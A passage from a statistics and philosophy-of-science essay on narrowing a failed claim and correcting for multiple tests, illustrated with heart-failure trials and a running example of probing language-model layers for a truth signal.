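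One pupil, Delta, protects the formula by redefining "polyhedron" so that the hollow cube isn't one. A research team does the same if it decides after seeing the plot that the early layers never counted as places where a model could represent truth. Another pupil, Beta, admits the exceptions and excludes them one by one, first polyhedra with cavities, then those with tunnels, and then those with "multiple structure" after the teacher mentions two tetrahedra joined along an edge. Lakatos calls this exception-barring. The teacher objects that each new version just removes the latest counterexample, and asks how Beta can know that the list of exceptions is complete.

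Beta then stops listing exceptions and restricts the claim to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The teacher objects that there may still be exceptions among the convex polyhedra, that the formula may hold for many of the polyhedra Beta excluded, and that Beta drew the boundary without looking at the proof. The same objections apply to narrowing a claim from 32 layers to layer 17. The signal may be absent there too, layers 16 and 18 may carry a signal that was too weak for the test to detect, and the team hasn't gone back to ask why it expected a signal in every layer.

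Lakatos himself prefers to find the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks and make that step a condition of the theorem. The proof in the dialogue begins by removing one face of the polyhedron and stretching the rest out flat, which is impossible for the hollow cube. The improved theorem therefore covers polyhedra that can be stretched flat this way. In Gregory Currie's notation, a conjecture about every P becomes a theorem about every P′, where P′ collects the premises that the proof uses. The boundary comes from the proof, so somebody could have drawn it without having seen the hollow cube.

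A team studying a language model has no proof, but it usually has a reason for its claim. Suppose it expected a signal in all 32 layers because it assumed that truth is represented from the first layer on. After the test fails, the team realises that the model must first retrieve what it has stored about the statement's subject, so the signal can appear only after the layers that do this. The new claim is also narrower, but it leads to predictions that did not come from the plot. Blocking the retrieval should remove the signal at layer 17, and statements that combine two facts should produce it at a later layer. Lakatos later made new predictions the general standard in his work on research programmes. He called a series of revisions progressive if they predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if they only explain facts already known.

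This standard is weak in practice because reasons are easy to invent. If the bump had been at layer 9, the team could probably have told an equally neat story about it. A plausible mechanism provides little evidence until somebody tests one of the new predictions, as a well-known pair of heart-failure trials shows.

### Amlodipine: a subgroup effect that vanished

The first trial, PRAISE (the Prospective Randomized Amlodipine Survival Evaluation), tested amlodipine, a drug that relaxes blood vessels, in 1,153 patients with severe chronic heart failure. Before assigning treatments at random, the investigators separated patients whose heart failure came from diseased coronary arteries (ischaemic) from those with another cause (non-ischaemic). Over 6 to 33 months, 39% of patients on amlodipine and 42% on placebo died or went into hospital with a major cardiovascular event (p = 0.31), so the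 broad claim failed. Amlodipine made no difference to the ischaemic patients, but among the non-ischaemic patients the risk of death was 46% lower on amlodipine than on placebo (p < 0.001).

Packer, Schiattarella and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Characterization of Phenotypic Heterogeneity Provide Mechanistic Insights or Influence the Response to Treatment?* why this subgroup result looked unusually convincing. Milton Packer led both amlodipine trials, so he knows the result first-hand. The outcome was clinically important, the investigators had planned the comparison and built it into the randomisation, and the difference between the two subgroups had a p-value of 0.004. The result also had a possible explanation, which Packer and colleagues now call an "imagined mechanism". Patients with non-ischaemic disease might have spasms in the small vessels of the heart, which amlodipine could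 relieve.

The investigators then tested the narrower claim in PRAISE-2 on 1,654 new patients, all with non-ischaemic disease. *Effect of amlodipine on the survival of patients with severe chronic heart failure* (2013) reports that 278 patients died on amlodipine and 262 on placebo over a median of 33 months. The hazard ratio, which is the death rate on the drug divided by the death rate on placebo, was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.29. The investigators used the same protocol and dose as before, so a change in method is unlikely to explain the different result.

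This failure is much more informative than the team's failed average over 32 layers. The lower end of the interval is an 8% reduction in the death rate, so the data are hard to reconcile with any large benefit, let alone one of 46%. Combining the non-ischaemic patients from both trials gave a hazard ratio of 0.97. That figure is biased in the drug's favour because it includes the data that suggested the claim, and it still shows no effect.

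CardioExchange's *Faint PRAISE* (2013) criticised the 13-year gap between the first presentation of PRAISE-2 and its publication. Such delays distort the picture of how often narrowed claims hold up, because anyone relying on journals in the meantime would have found the striking subgroup result but no full report of its failure.

### Isosorbide dinitrate and hydralazine: a subgroup effect that held

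The other series began with the Vasodilator-Heart Failure Trials, or V-HeFT. In V-HeFT I, from 1980 to 1985, investigators assigned 642 men to placebo, prazosin, or a combination of isosorbide dinitrate and hydralazine. Both treatments widen blood vessels. Wiki Journal Club's *V HeFT* describes the combination's survival benefit as borderline significant and notes that the FDA did not approve the combination on this evidence. V-HeFT II compared the combination with enalapril, an ACE inhibitor, in 804 men between 1985 and 1990. Enalapril did better, and the combination lost favour, according to NEJM Clinician.

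The investigators had not designed either trial to compare racial groups, but about 28% of the participants were African American (Colvin-Adams and Taylor), so researchers could compare the groups afterward. Cohn and Carson (2002) give the results in *Methods of Treating and Preventing Congestive Heart Failure with Hydralazine Compounds*, a patent belonging to NitroMed, which had a financial interest in them. In V-HeFT I, 15 of 49 Black patients died on the combination, compared with 35 of 79 on placebo (p = 0.04). White patients showed no benefit. In V-HeFT II, Black patients did about equally well on either treatment, with 39 of 109 dying on the combination and 39 of 106 on enalapril, while white patients did better on enalapril. The p-value for the difference between the races was 0.09.

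The American College of Cardiology's *African-American Heart Failure Trial* (2010) notes that cardiologists regarded these findings as exploratory because they came from subgroups. That trial, A-HeFT, retested them. In *Combination of isosorbide dinitrate and hydralazine in blacks with heart failure*, Taylor, Ziesche and colleagues (2004) assigned 1,050 Black patients with advanced heart failure to a fixed dose of the combination or to placebo, on top of their standard treatment. The main outcome, a score combining death, first hospitalisation for heart failure and change in quality of life, favoured the combination (p = 0.01). The investigators stopped the trial early because 10.2% of the placebo group had died, compared with 6.2% of the treated group (hazard ratio 0.57).

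Stopping a trial early for benefit tends to exaggerate the effect, for the same reason that reporting only passing results does, so the true reduction in deaths may well be less than 43%. But the claim held up in conditions quite different from those of the trials that suggested it. The V-HeFT participants were all men, and V-HeFT I took place before doctors used ACE inhibitors for heart failure. About 40% of the A-HeFT patients were women, and the combination worked when added to newer drugs.

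### What separated the two series

Before the retests, the amlodipine subgroup was the better bet. Its investigators had planned the comparison in advance, whereas the V-HeFT comparison by race was retrospective. The p-value for the difference between subgroups was 0.004 in PRAISE and 0.09 in V-HeFT II. (For V-HeFT I, Cohn and Carson report an "interaction analysis" with p = 0.043, but they don't make clear whether this refers to the difference between the races or to the effect in Black patients.) Both the advance planning and the smaller p-value favored the finding that later failed its retest.

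A p-value of 0.004 is less impressive given how many trials there are. If 200 trials each had one planned comparison between subgroups, and there were no real differences, at least one would more likely than not have a p-value that small. Investigators also choose which subgroups to retest based on striking results. PRAISE could have followed every rule and still got its result by chance.

The evidence for each proposed mechanism distinguishes the cases a little better. The idea about vessel spasm seems to have had little support apart from the result it explained. In the other series, Cohn and Carson could cite earlier studies of high blood pressure in which Black and white patients had responded differently to ACE inhibitors. NEJM Clinician mentions some evidence of racial differences in the availability of nitric oxide, which the combination might address. This evidence didn't depend on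 the V-HeFT data, so chance in those trials can't account for it. But much of it concerned ACE inhibitors, and it gave a better reason to expect enalapril to work less well in Black patients than to expect the combination to work well.

Packer and colleagues suggest that a subgroup finding deserves "a modicum of confidence" if the trial showed an effect in its patients as a whole and later trials of the same or similar treatments repeated the subgroup result. The first condition would not have helped much here, since both V-HeFT I and PRAISE had borderline effects on survival among all patients (p = 0.07 for death in PRAISE). The second requires new data, and only new data clearly distinguished the two drugs.

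Two series are too few to show how often narrowed claims survive. Packer and colleagues describe three more heart-failure trials with no overall effect but significant differences between planned subgroups, none of which held up in later trials. In one of the three, the drug perindopril appeared to reduce risk by 62% in patients with a previous heart attack and to do very little for the others. Some of the later trials tested related drugs, so they are weaker retests than PRAISE-2. Packer and colleagues also use the examples to argue against dividing up heart-failure patients in complicated ways, so the examples are not a random sample. Even so, they suggest that a promising subgroup result in a failed trial is due to luck more often than not.

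This background rate affects how convincing a pass on fresh data should be. Suppose one model in ten has a signal of four standard errors at a single layer and the rest have no signal. A team tests the average over all layers, and if that fails, it tests the best-looking layer on new statements at the 5% level. When the second test passes, there is a real signal about 65% of the time. If half of all models had such a signal, the figure would be 94%. Independent evidence for a mechanism matters because it moves a claim from the one-in-ten case towards the one-in-two case. A stricter final test also makes a pass more convincing. With a cut-off of 0.005, the 65% rises to about 94%, and the test still finds a signal of this size 92% of the time.

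### Testing the difference

A-HeFT showed that the combination works in Black patients. The trial could not show that the combination works better in them than in other people, because it enrolled only Black patients. The lack of a significant benefit for white patients in V-HeFT I doesn't show this either, because a treatment can help a group without the result reaching significance.

A pass in one subset and a failure in another is weak evidence that the two differ. Suppose two layers both have a true accuracy of 52.7%. Passing requires 527 correct answers out of 1,000, so each layer will pass about half the time. If their errors are independent, one will pass and the other fail in about half of all experiments. A team could then report that the signal is at layer 17 and not at layer 18, even though both layers have the same true accuracy.

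To claim a difference, the team has to test it directly. For two independent estimates d₁ and d₂ with standard errors s₁ and s₂, the test statistic is

z = (d₁ − d₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²).

In clinical trials, this is called a test of interaction. For example, the hazard ratio for non-ischaemic patients was 0.54 in PRAISE and 1.09 in PRAISE-2. On the log scale, these are −0.62 and 0.09, with standard errors of about 0.19 and 0.09 (calculated from the published intervals). The difference is 0.70 with a standard error of 0.21, so z is about 3.3. Random error alone would rarely produce so large a gap between two trials of the same drug in the same kind of patient. But the formula assumes that nobody chose the estimates for their size, and investigators ran PRAISE-2 because the first estimate was so large.

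Comparing layers requires a slightly different calculation, because probes at different layers usually classify the same statements and their errors are correlated. The team can set aside the statements that both probes got right or both got wrong, and compare how many of the rest each probe got right. Suppose layer 17 gets 528 of 1,000 right, which passes, and layer 18 gets 524, which fails. If 127 statements were correct only at layer 17 and 123 only at layer 18, then z = (127 − 123)/√250, or about 0.25, which gives no reason to think that the layers differ.

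Selection affects this test as well. Even if no layer carries any signal, the highest of 32 layers will usually be significantly better than the average of the others on the data used to pick it. The comparison therefore also needs fresh statements, which were not used in the plot that suggested layer 17.

Testing whether a treatment works better in one group of patients than another may require many patients. If a trial divides its patients into two equal groups, the estimated difference between the groups has a standard error twice as large as that of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many patients. A trial large enough to detect the overall effect is often far too small to show which patients benefit most.

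## Whether separately registered tests need a joint correction

When the team collects new statements for every round, the false positive rate is 5% for the test of layer 17 and 14.3% for the three rounds together. Whether layer 17 passes depends on which of these rates the team must hold to 5%. The probe's 527 correct answers out of 1,000 (p = 0.047) are enough at the usual cut-off of 0.05. If the team must divide that cut-off by three, to about 0.017, the probe would need 535 correct answers, so the test fails.

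### The argument for a correction

The first premise is that the final, successful claim was chosen in light of earlier failures. With fresh data, choosing it this way does not raise the error rate, and the 14.3% comes entirely from making three attempts.

The next premise is that an error rate is a property of a whole procedure. A p-value already depends on what would have happened with other data, and with other data the team might have stopped after the first or second round. The team's procedure was to test narrower and narrower claims until one passed, so the error rate should cover the whole sequence of tests.

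The difficulty is deciding where a procedure ends. Suppose the team publishes its two failures and gives up. Another team reads the paper, registers a claim about layer 17 and gets 527 of 1,000 right. The test and the data are the same as before, but the second team ran only one round. If its result needs no correction, the verdict on layer 17 depends on who ran the test. If it does need one, the procedure spans two teams, and it is hard to say why it should stop there. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (Rubin, 2025) describes a related worry of the statistician Ronald Fisher, who thought scientists seldom understand an experiment well enough to say what would count as repeating it.

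The rest of the argument is arithmetic showing that the procedure passes false claims more often than any one of its tests does. Nobody disputes the 14.3%, but it is the probability that at least one of three false claims passes. A reader interested only in layer 17 can fairly ask why the other two tests are relevant.

### Rubin's rule

Rubin builds a general position on that question, which he calls the formal inference approach. The error rate that matters is the one for the conclusion a researcher reports, and the logical form of the conclusion settles which tests count. If the team concludes that layer 17 carries the signal, only the test of layer 17 could have misled it. If it concludes that at least one of several hypotheses holds, any of their tests could have misled it, and it owes a joint correction. For the running example, the rule gives these results:

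| Conclusion | Tests that count | Cut-off for each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 17 carries the signal | The last one | 0.05 | Pass (p = 0.047) |
| At least one of the three registered claims is true | All three | About 0.017 | Fail |
| All three registered claims are true | All three, and each must pass | 0.05 | Fail |

On this view, the other rounds do not "inflate" the error rate for layer 17 from 5% to 14.3%, because the two rates belong to different hypotheses. Rubin compares them to the error rates of two brands of pregnancy test. If one brand is less accurate, nobody calls its error rate an inflated version of the other's.

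The rule also excludes the opposite inference, from a set of claims to one of its members. A joint test with a 5% error rate supports only the joint conclusion that there is a signal somewhere in the set. Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections*, calls it a fallacy to use a family's error rate for a conclusion about one member. A Bonferroni scan of 32 layers can still locate a signal, since each layer has its own test with an error rate of 0.16%. But by Rubin's rule, that threshold is much stricter than necessary for a team that wants to report on layers one at a time.

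Rubin does call for a correction when researchers might test the same hypothesis in more than one way. If they would drop a questionnaire item in some samples and keep it in others, he recommends halving the significance cut-off. A team that would have tried a second kind of probe at layer 17 therefore needs a correction, while a team that moved from a band of layers to a single layer does not.

The rule is harder to accept when a researcher picks the best result from a single dataset. In Rubin's example, a researcher runs 20 tests and reports only the thirteenth, the only significant one. Rubin agrees that the chance of at least one false positive was as high as 64%, but maintains that the error rate for the thirteenth hypothesis is 5%. He is right in the sense that the thirteenth test would wrongly pass in 5% of samples, but readers hear about it only when it passes. If a model has no signal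 and its layers are independent, a team that always tests the best-looking of 32 layers on the same data will have a result to report 80.6% of the time, and all of those results will be false. Rubin accepts that hiding null results can bias conclusions about a theory, but he doesn't count that bias as part of the error rate.

### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the procedure much more weight. She argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed, or passed less well, if it were false. When a procedure had little chance of exposing an error, she calls the result "bad evidence, no test". Anything that makes it easier for false claims to pass makes a test less severe, including running other tests without reporting them.

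Rubin illustrates Mayo's view with a case close to the running example. A researcher registers three tests at the 5% level and reports only the one that passed. The reported error rate is 5%, so the test seems to have a severity of at least 0.95. Counting all three tests raises the error rate to 14% and lowers the minimum severity to 0.86. Mayo thinks registration is useful mainly because it lets outsiders find the unreported tests.

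Mayo ties severity to a particular claim as well as to a test and a result, and requires the error rate to be relevant to that claim. The team at layer 17 therefore doesn't get the lower figure just because it also ran three tests. If layer 17 had no signal, a test on new statements would have failed at least 95% of the time. If no layer had a signal, the whole series would have ended without a pass about 86% of the time. So with fresh data and full reporting, her definition can be read as giving the same two answers as Rubin's rule, one for "layer 17" and one for "somewhere". The two accounts clearly differ when the team reuses its data. If it picked the best of 32 independent layers in a model with no signal, it would get no pass only 19% of the time, so on Mayo's account a pass would mean very little.

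On her account, the reason for a choice also matters. Mayo and the statistician David Cox describe a researcher who planned to relate two variables directly but related their logarithms instead. The result needs an adjustment if the researcher switched because the second p-value was smaller, but not if the logarithms fitted the test's assumptions better. Rubin asks what happens when the second analysis has both a smaller p-value and a better fit, since readers would then have to know the researcher's motive. Readers would face this problem with a team that dropped its early layers because of a fault in the recordings and also got a smaller p-value by doing so. The motive would not matter if the team tested the remaining layers on fresh data.

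Rubin also doubts that registration reveals as much about severity as Mayo's followers believe. He argues that it has no bearing on severity as Popper defined it, because Popper's measure compares how probable a result is with and without the hypothesis, regardless of how the researcher came to choose either. Even on Mayo's definition, he thinks registration fails if researchers may depart from their plans. Suppose a researcher registers a standard t-test, finds that the two groups have unequal variances, and switches to a version that allows for this. Other samples would have called for other changes, and nobody can calculate the error rate without listing them all, which is impossible. Averaging over studies of five fields, Rubin estimates that about three-quarters of registered studies depart from their plans at least once.

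A narrowing series is open to the same objection. The figure of 14.3% holds only if the team would have stopped after three rounds, and readers can't know that unless the team registered that limit. The team might have gone on to test layer 17 for statements about geography, and then for short statements about geography. But an unknown error rate may still be low, and a reliable upper limit is often good enough. For example, the two versions of the t-test give similar answers when the groups are similar in size, so switching between them can't add much error. A team can limit the error of its series by registering a maximum number of rounds before the first one.

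### Counting every registered test

The Center for Open Science, which runs a widely used registry, encourages researchers to register as much as they can, but still expects them to take into account how many tests they run. Its *Future-proof your research. Preregister your next study* gives the example of a researcher who registers 100 tests, reports all of them, and gets five with p-values below 0.05. Those five may well be false positives, and a paper that discussed only them could badly mislead readers. Planning in advance is therefore "necessary but not sufficient". The center wants researchers to interpret every planned test, and notes that good designs often have only a few key tests or include a planned adjustment for many.

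*The Preregistration Revolution*, by Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, describes a case closer to narrowing. Brandon, an imaginary scientist in a high-risk field, registers every experiment and gets a positive result about once in 20 tries. Each experiment is properly registered, but chance alone would produce positive results about that often. Nosek and colleagues advise him to report all 20 experiments and repeat the one that worked. Repeating it tests the same claim again, which a narrowing team doesn't do unless it registers layer 17 a second time.

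In other guidance from the center, *One Preregistration to Rule Them All?*, DeHaven (2018) treats it as normal for a paper to describe a series of studies, each registered before its own data came in. DeHaven objects to a team that registers 100 tests and publishes the five that passed, promising the rest for later. This is compatible with the center's apparently stricter advice if the paper includes every study. Readers of the layer 17 paper would then see one pass in three attempts, the last of them barely below the cut-off, and could discount the pass for themselves.

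Registries don't guarantee that readers will see every test. The Center for Open Science lets researchers keep a registration private for up to four years, and Nosek and colleagues note that AsPredicted, another service, lets them keep one private indefinitely. DeHaven says researchers commonly register only the final study in a series. Papers on registered studies can also report results selectively. In one sample of registered studies that Nosek and colleagues cite, 70% of the published papers left out at least one measured outcome. The papers included 96% of the consistently significant findings but only 35% of the null ones.

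A team could register the whole series at the start, as a decision tree in which each failure leads to a narrower claim. The Center for Open Science recommends such trees for choices like which test to use if the data are not normally distributed. But Nosek and colleagues warn that researchers can build bias into a tree, for example by planning to try one data exclusion rule after another until a p-value falls below 0.05. A registered plan to keep narrowing a claim until a test passes has the same weakness. Readers can see the plan and work out its error rate, but that rate is still 14.3% for three rounds at a cut-off of 0.05.

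### Partial pooling instead of a correction

Bayesian statisticians start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how large the effects might be before anybody sees the data, and update it with the data to get a posterior distribution. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that this approach can make corrections unnecessary. They rarely believe that an effect is exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives in the usual sense than about getting an effect's direction wrong or badly misjudging its size.

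Gelman and colleagues propose a multilevel model, which treats the effects in different groups as draws from one common distribution and uses all the groups to estimate it. This moves every group's estimate towards the overall average, and noisy estimates the furthest, which is called partial pooling. They apply the model to a programme for premature and low-birth-weight infants that ran at eight sites. Separate tests found a significant effect at seven sites. A Bonferroni correction reduced this to five by widening the interval around each estimate without moving the estimates. The multilevel model moved the estimates closer together.

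To see how this works for layers, suppose that the team is steering the model and estimates an effect of 0.30 at layer 17, with a standard error of 0.15. Taken alone, the estimate is two standard errors above zero and passes. Suppose also that the true effects at different layers are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10. The mean of the posterior distribution for layer 17 is then

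0.30 × 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.09,

and its standard deviation is

√(1 / (1/0.10² + 1/0.15²)) ≈ 0.08.

The estimate has fallen from 0.30 to 0.09. The effect still has about an 87% chance of being positive, but the 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.26. A Bonferroni correction for 32 layers would leave the estimate at 0.30 and widen the interval, which would then run from −0.17 to 0.77. Neither result supports a firm claim, but they suggest very different plans for the next round, because detecting an effect of 0.09 takes about ten times as much data as detecting one of 0.30.

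This calculation doesn't use the number of layers or rounds. It is cautious because it assumes a spread of 0.10, which means an estimate must be about 3.5 standard errors above zero before the interval excludes zero. This is stricter than Bonferroni, which requires 3.2 for 32 layers. If the spread were 0.30, about 2.2 standard errors would be enough, and the team's estimate would shrink only to 0.24. The team can also keep its old data, including the results that first suggested layer 17. If new statements gave 0.30 again, the combined estimate would shrink to 0.14. If the model is right, the shrinkage already accounts for the luck that may have put layer 17 on top.

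A lot therefore depends on the spread, which the team can estimate only from results at many layers. If it publishes only the last round, readers have no other results to pool it with. The bell-shaped distribution also fits poorly when one layer has a strong signal and the other 31 have none, which is the case where narrowing is most attractive. With the spread set at 0.10, a *true* effect of 0.30 would be estimated at 0.09 on average. A prior that allows for a few large effects would shrink the estimate less. Neighbouring layers may also resemble one another. If so, it would be better to pool towards a curve that varies with depth, which the models that Gelman and colleagues describe can do.

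Gelman later admitted, in *In one of life's horrible ironies, I wrote a paper*, that he now spent lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons, and he contrasted the 2009 title with that of his article with Loken on forking paths. A reader replied that the earlier title should have included the condition "if we use (Bayesian) hierarchical modeling". The two articles are consistent with that condition. But a team that reports a p-value for layer 17 can't cite the Bayesian argument to justify leaving it uncorrected.

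### Two studies from 2026

Mishchenko and Gavrilin (2026), in *LawKAN*, built the mathematical rule for combining rotations or movements into a layer of a neural network, and compared the result with other methods on simulated data, sensors and robot arms. They wrote down 130 predictions in an internal log before the runs. Eighty-three met the standard they had set, 14 went in the right direction but fell short, and 29 turned out false. The other four had no clear result or never applied. Unless they say otherwise, they did not adjust any p-value for the other tests.

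By Rubin's rule, the paper doesn't need a joint correction, because it reports on particular comparisons. Someone who follows Mayo would want to know how many tests there were, which can be counted from the log. If all 130 predictions had been wrong and each had a 5% chance of passing anyway, about six or seven would have passed. Luck alone could hardly account for the 83 that did, although this comparison favors the paper, since many of the predictions were not significance tests and some may have been easy to meet.

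Mishchenko and Gavrilin also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Of the 87 tests they had recorded, 72 remained significant at the 5% level, including every difference that the paper describes as significant. The headline results therefore don't depend on whether the tests need a joint correction.

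However, a correction can only cover the tests that somebody counts. In a table comparing methods on four robots, Mishchenko and Gavrilin correct for the 11 p-values shown. Three of those p-values come from whichever version of one model did best on the robot in question, a different version each time. The 11 do not include the comparisons used to choose those versions. Mishchenko and Gavrilin also offer the dated original of the log only to editors and reviewers, so most readers have to take its timing on trust.

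Cacioli publicly registered four hypotheses and chose not to correct for testing all four because each "addresses a distinct theoretical prediction". But the fourth hypothesis follows from the first. The first was that naming an object would make a model more likely to repeat that noun in all nine combinations of model size and training length. The fourth was that no combination would show the opposite tendency. Cacioli lists both as confirmed, but confirming the fourth adds no evidence beyond the first.

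A correction would not have changed the result for the first hypothesis, whose largest p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹³. That figure treats 100 results as independent when they come from 20 test items and five models, but even 17 successes in 20 independent trials would give a p-value of about 0.001. A correction would have changed the result for the second hypothesis, about the models' responses to made-up words. Each combination had only five models, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/32, or about 0.031, which all nine combinations reached. If Cacioli had divided the cut-off by four, to 0.0125, the hypothesis could not have passed with any data. Researchers who expect readers to demand a correction need to plan for it when choosing the sample size.

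Neither Rubin's argument nor Mayo's depends on whether the hypotheses are distinct. Under Rubin's rule, Cacioli needs no correction because the paper gives a separate verdict on each hypothesis, and that would be true even if the hypotheses were nearly identical. A reader who cares about the chance of at least one false positive still has reason to worry when the hypotheses are unrelated, because four independent tests of unrelated false hypotheses at the 5% level have an 18.5% chance of producing one.

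### What the conclusion asserts and who pays for an error

The team may claim only that layer 17 carries the signal in its results section, but the paper's title will probably state that the model has an internal signal for truth. A pass in any of the three rounds would have justified that title, so it is an "at least one" conclusion and needs the stricter cut-off even by Rubin's rule. A false positive in any round could have led the team to this broad conclusion, while only a false positive at layer 17 could have led it to the narrow one. The rule can therefore allow the narrow conclusion and forbid the broad one, odd as that seems when the first implies the second. To apply the rule, readers have to ask what the team would have written if another round had passed. Rubin's approach was supposed to avoid such questions about what might have happened by considering only the reported conclusions.

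The team can decide in advance whether its tests need a joint correction. Before the first round, it drafts the claim it would publish if each round's test passed. If it would publish the same claim after a pass in any of several rounds, those rounds share an error rate and need a joint correction. If it would publish only a statement about the particular layers it had tested, Rubin's argument for leaving each test uncorrected is strong, as long as the data are fresh and the paper reports the failures.

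The right cut-off also depends on who is affected by a mistake. If the team only wants to decide where to run its next experiment, a false positive wastes some of its computing time, and a missed signal may mean it misses the discovery. Lowering the cut-off to 0.017 would reduce the chance of detecting a true accuracy of 55% from 93% to 84%, and of detecting 52% from about a third to 18%. A team that bears the consequences of both errors itself can reasonably stay at 0.05.

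Another company that builds and relies on a lie detector reading layer 17 has good reason to insist on using the error rate of the whole series, even if the team sees no need for it. The company did not choose how many rounds the team would run, and it hears mainly about claims that passed. If 100 teams searched models with no signal, each stopping at its first pass or after three rounds, about 14 would offer it a false result. With a cut-off of 0.017 in every round, about five would. The company also needs to know how accurate the detector will be, and a shrunken estimate is more useful for that than a pass at either cut-off.

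## Testing a claim and its subsets together

A team that has measured all 32 layers on one set of 1,000 statements can test the broad claim and every narrower one on those statements, look at all the results, and only then decide whether to write about the whole network, a band of layers or layer 17. Without correction, this can give a false positive rate as high as 80.6%, the rate for picking the best of 32 independent layers. Several methods bring the rate back to 5% by correcting in advance for every claim the team might make. These methods reduce statistical power, by an amount that depends on choices the team has to make before it sees the results.

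### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni scan compares each layer's p-value with 0.05/32, or 0.00156. With Holm's method, which improves on this, the team sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/32, the next with 0.05/31, the next with 0.05/30, and so on. The team stops at the first p-value above its cut-off and accepts every layer before it. Suppose layer 17 has a p-value of 0.0004, layer 16 has 0.0016, and the rest are above 0.01. Both methods accept layer 17, but only Holm's also accepts layer 16, because 0.0016 is just below 0.05/31, or 0.00161.

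To see why the looser cut-offs are safe, suppose 20 of the 32 layers have no signal. Before Holm's method first accepts one of these 20 by mistake, it can have accepted at most the 12 layers with signal, so the cut-off at that point is at most 0.05/20. The chance that any of the 20 empty layers has a p-value that small is at most 20 × 0.05/20 = 5%. The same argument works for any number of empty layers and any correlation between them.

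Every layer that passes Bonferroni also passes Holm, so a team that only wants a list of layers has no reason to use Bonferroni. Holm's advantage is tiny if few layers carry a signal but becomes useful when many do, because the cut-off rises with each pass and reaches 0.05/8, or 0.00625, after 24 passes.

### Closed testing on three layers

Both methods come from closed testing, a more general method that also covers claims about bands. Suppose there are only three layers, 16, 17 and 18, with p-values of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.20.

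The team first lists every set of layers it could make a claim about. Three layers give seven sets, and each set's null hypothesis is that none of its layers carries a signal. Before seeing the data, the team chooses a test of each null at the 5% level, called a local test. Here it uses Bonferroni, which rejects a set's null if the smallest p-value in the set is at most 0.05 divided by the number of layers in the set. The team then claims a signal in a set only if the local tests reject the null for that set and for every larger set that contains it.

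| Set | Smallest p-value | Cut-off | Local test | Claim of a signal in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 17, 18 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | Rejects | Accepted |
| 16, 17 | 0.01 | 0.025 | Rejects | Accepted |
| 17, 18 | 0.01 | 0.025 | Rejects | Accepted |
| 16, 18 | 0.03 | 0.025 | Does not reject | Not accepted |
| 17 | 0.01 | 0.05 | Rejects | Accepted |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.05 | Rejects | Not accepted |
| 18 | 0.20 | 0.05 | Does not reject | Not accepted |

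Layer 16 would have passed if tested alone, but it fails here because the data are compatible with no signal at either layer 16 or layer 18. Holm's method gives the same answer (0.01 is below 0.0167, but 0.03 is above 0.025). It always will, because closed testing with Bonferroni local tests is Holm's method, as Tian, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *Large-scale simultaneous inference under dependence*.

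Suppose layers 16 and 18 are the empty ones. Any false claim must then be about layer 16, layer 18 or the pair. Closed testing accepts such a claim only if the local test rejects the null for the pair. That null is true, so the test rejects it at most 5% of the time. The same reasoning applies whichever layers are empty, so the team doesn't need to know which they are.

Tian and colleagues also cite a proof that any method for choosing the set afterwards is either a form of closed testing or no better than some closed test. Closed testing can require a lot of computation, since 32 layers form about 4.3 billion sets, but for many local tests, shortcuts give the exact answer almost instantly.

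### When the global test fails

Every set of layers lies inside the full set of 32, so closed testing allows a claim about layer 17 only if the local test for the full set rejects the global null. If the team registered the average over all layers as that test and it fails to reject, no claim is accepted, even if layer 17 has a p-value of one in a million. The team can't then switch to a different global test, because it would be choosing the test based on the data.

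So a failure that would prompt the next claim in a narrowing series here rules out every narrower claim tested on these statements. The team can still run a new round on fresh statements, but that would raise questions about joint correction.

The choice of global test can therefore change which layers pass. Suppose the three p-values are 0.70, 0.01 and 0.60, as they might be if only layer 17 had a signal. Layer 17 still passes the Bonferroni tests. A test of the average converts the p-values to standard errors above chance (−0.52, 2.33 and −0.25), adds them and divides by √3. The result is 0.89, well below the 1.645 required if the layers are independent, so layer 17 fails. With the original p-values of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.20, layers 16 and 17 both pass when the average is tested, but only layer 17 passes with Bonferroni.

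Averages do much worse at locating a signal among 32 layers. Every set that contains layer 17 has to pass, including the one that combines it with all the layers that scored below chance by luck. If the other 31 layers are independent and have no signal, layer 17 would need to be about 19 standard errors above chance, an accuracy of around 80%. Under Bonferroni it would need to be about three. A closed test built on averages can show that a signal exists somewhere, but it will almost never identify layer 17 as the location.

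Tian and colleagues describe a family of local tests with a single setting, r, that ranges from the smallest p-value (Bonferroni), through various kinds of average, to the largest p-value. With the largest p-value, closed testing accepts either all of the layers or none of them, which is the test of "every layer" again. They also measure how much choosing a set afterwards increases its p-value, by dividing the p-value after closed testing by the p-value from the local test alone. For Bonferroni and a small p-value, this ratio is the total number of layers divided by the number in the set, so it is 32 for a single layer and 4 for a band of 8. In their simulations, the ratio was generally lower for tests closer to a plain average. But a test can lose little from the correction and still have had no chance of finding a local signal, so a lower ratio isn't a reason to prefer averages.

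A team that can't guess which pattern to expect can split the 5% between the scan and the average. Its global test then rejects if the smallest p-value is at most 0.025/32 or if the average passes at the 2.5% level. With independent layers, this finds a signal of four standard errors at one layer about 80% of the time, and a signal of half a standard error at every layer about 81% of the time. The scan alone finds them 85% and 20% of the time, and the average alone 17% and 88%. Splitting seems worthwhile because the team loses only a few points of power compared with choosing the right test, and is much less likely to be blocked than if it chose the wrong one.

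### Fixed sequences, and widening instead of narrowing

Bonferroni and Holm spread the 5% over all the layers. If the team already has a favourite layer, it can use the full 5% there instead. In fixed-sequence testing, the team lists its claims in order before it sees the data and tests the first one at the 5% level. If that claim passes, the team tests the next one, also at the full 5%. Testing stops at the first failure, and no later claim can pass, however small its p-value.

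If the first false claim on the list is the fourth, the team can make an error only by reaching the fourth test and passing it, which happens at most 5% of the time. If the fourth test fails, the sequence ends and no later claims are tested.

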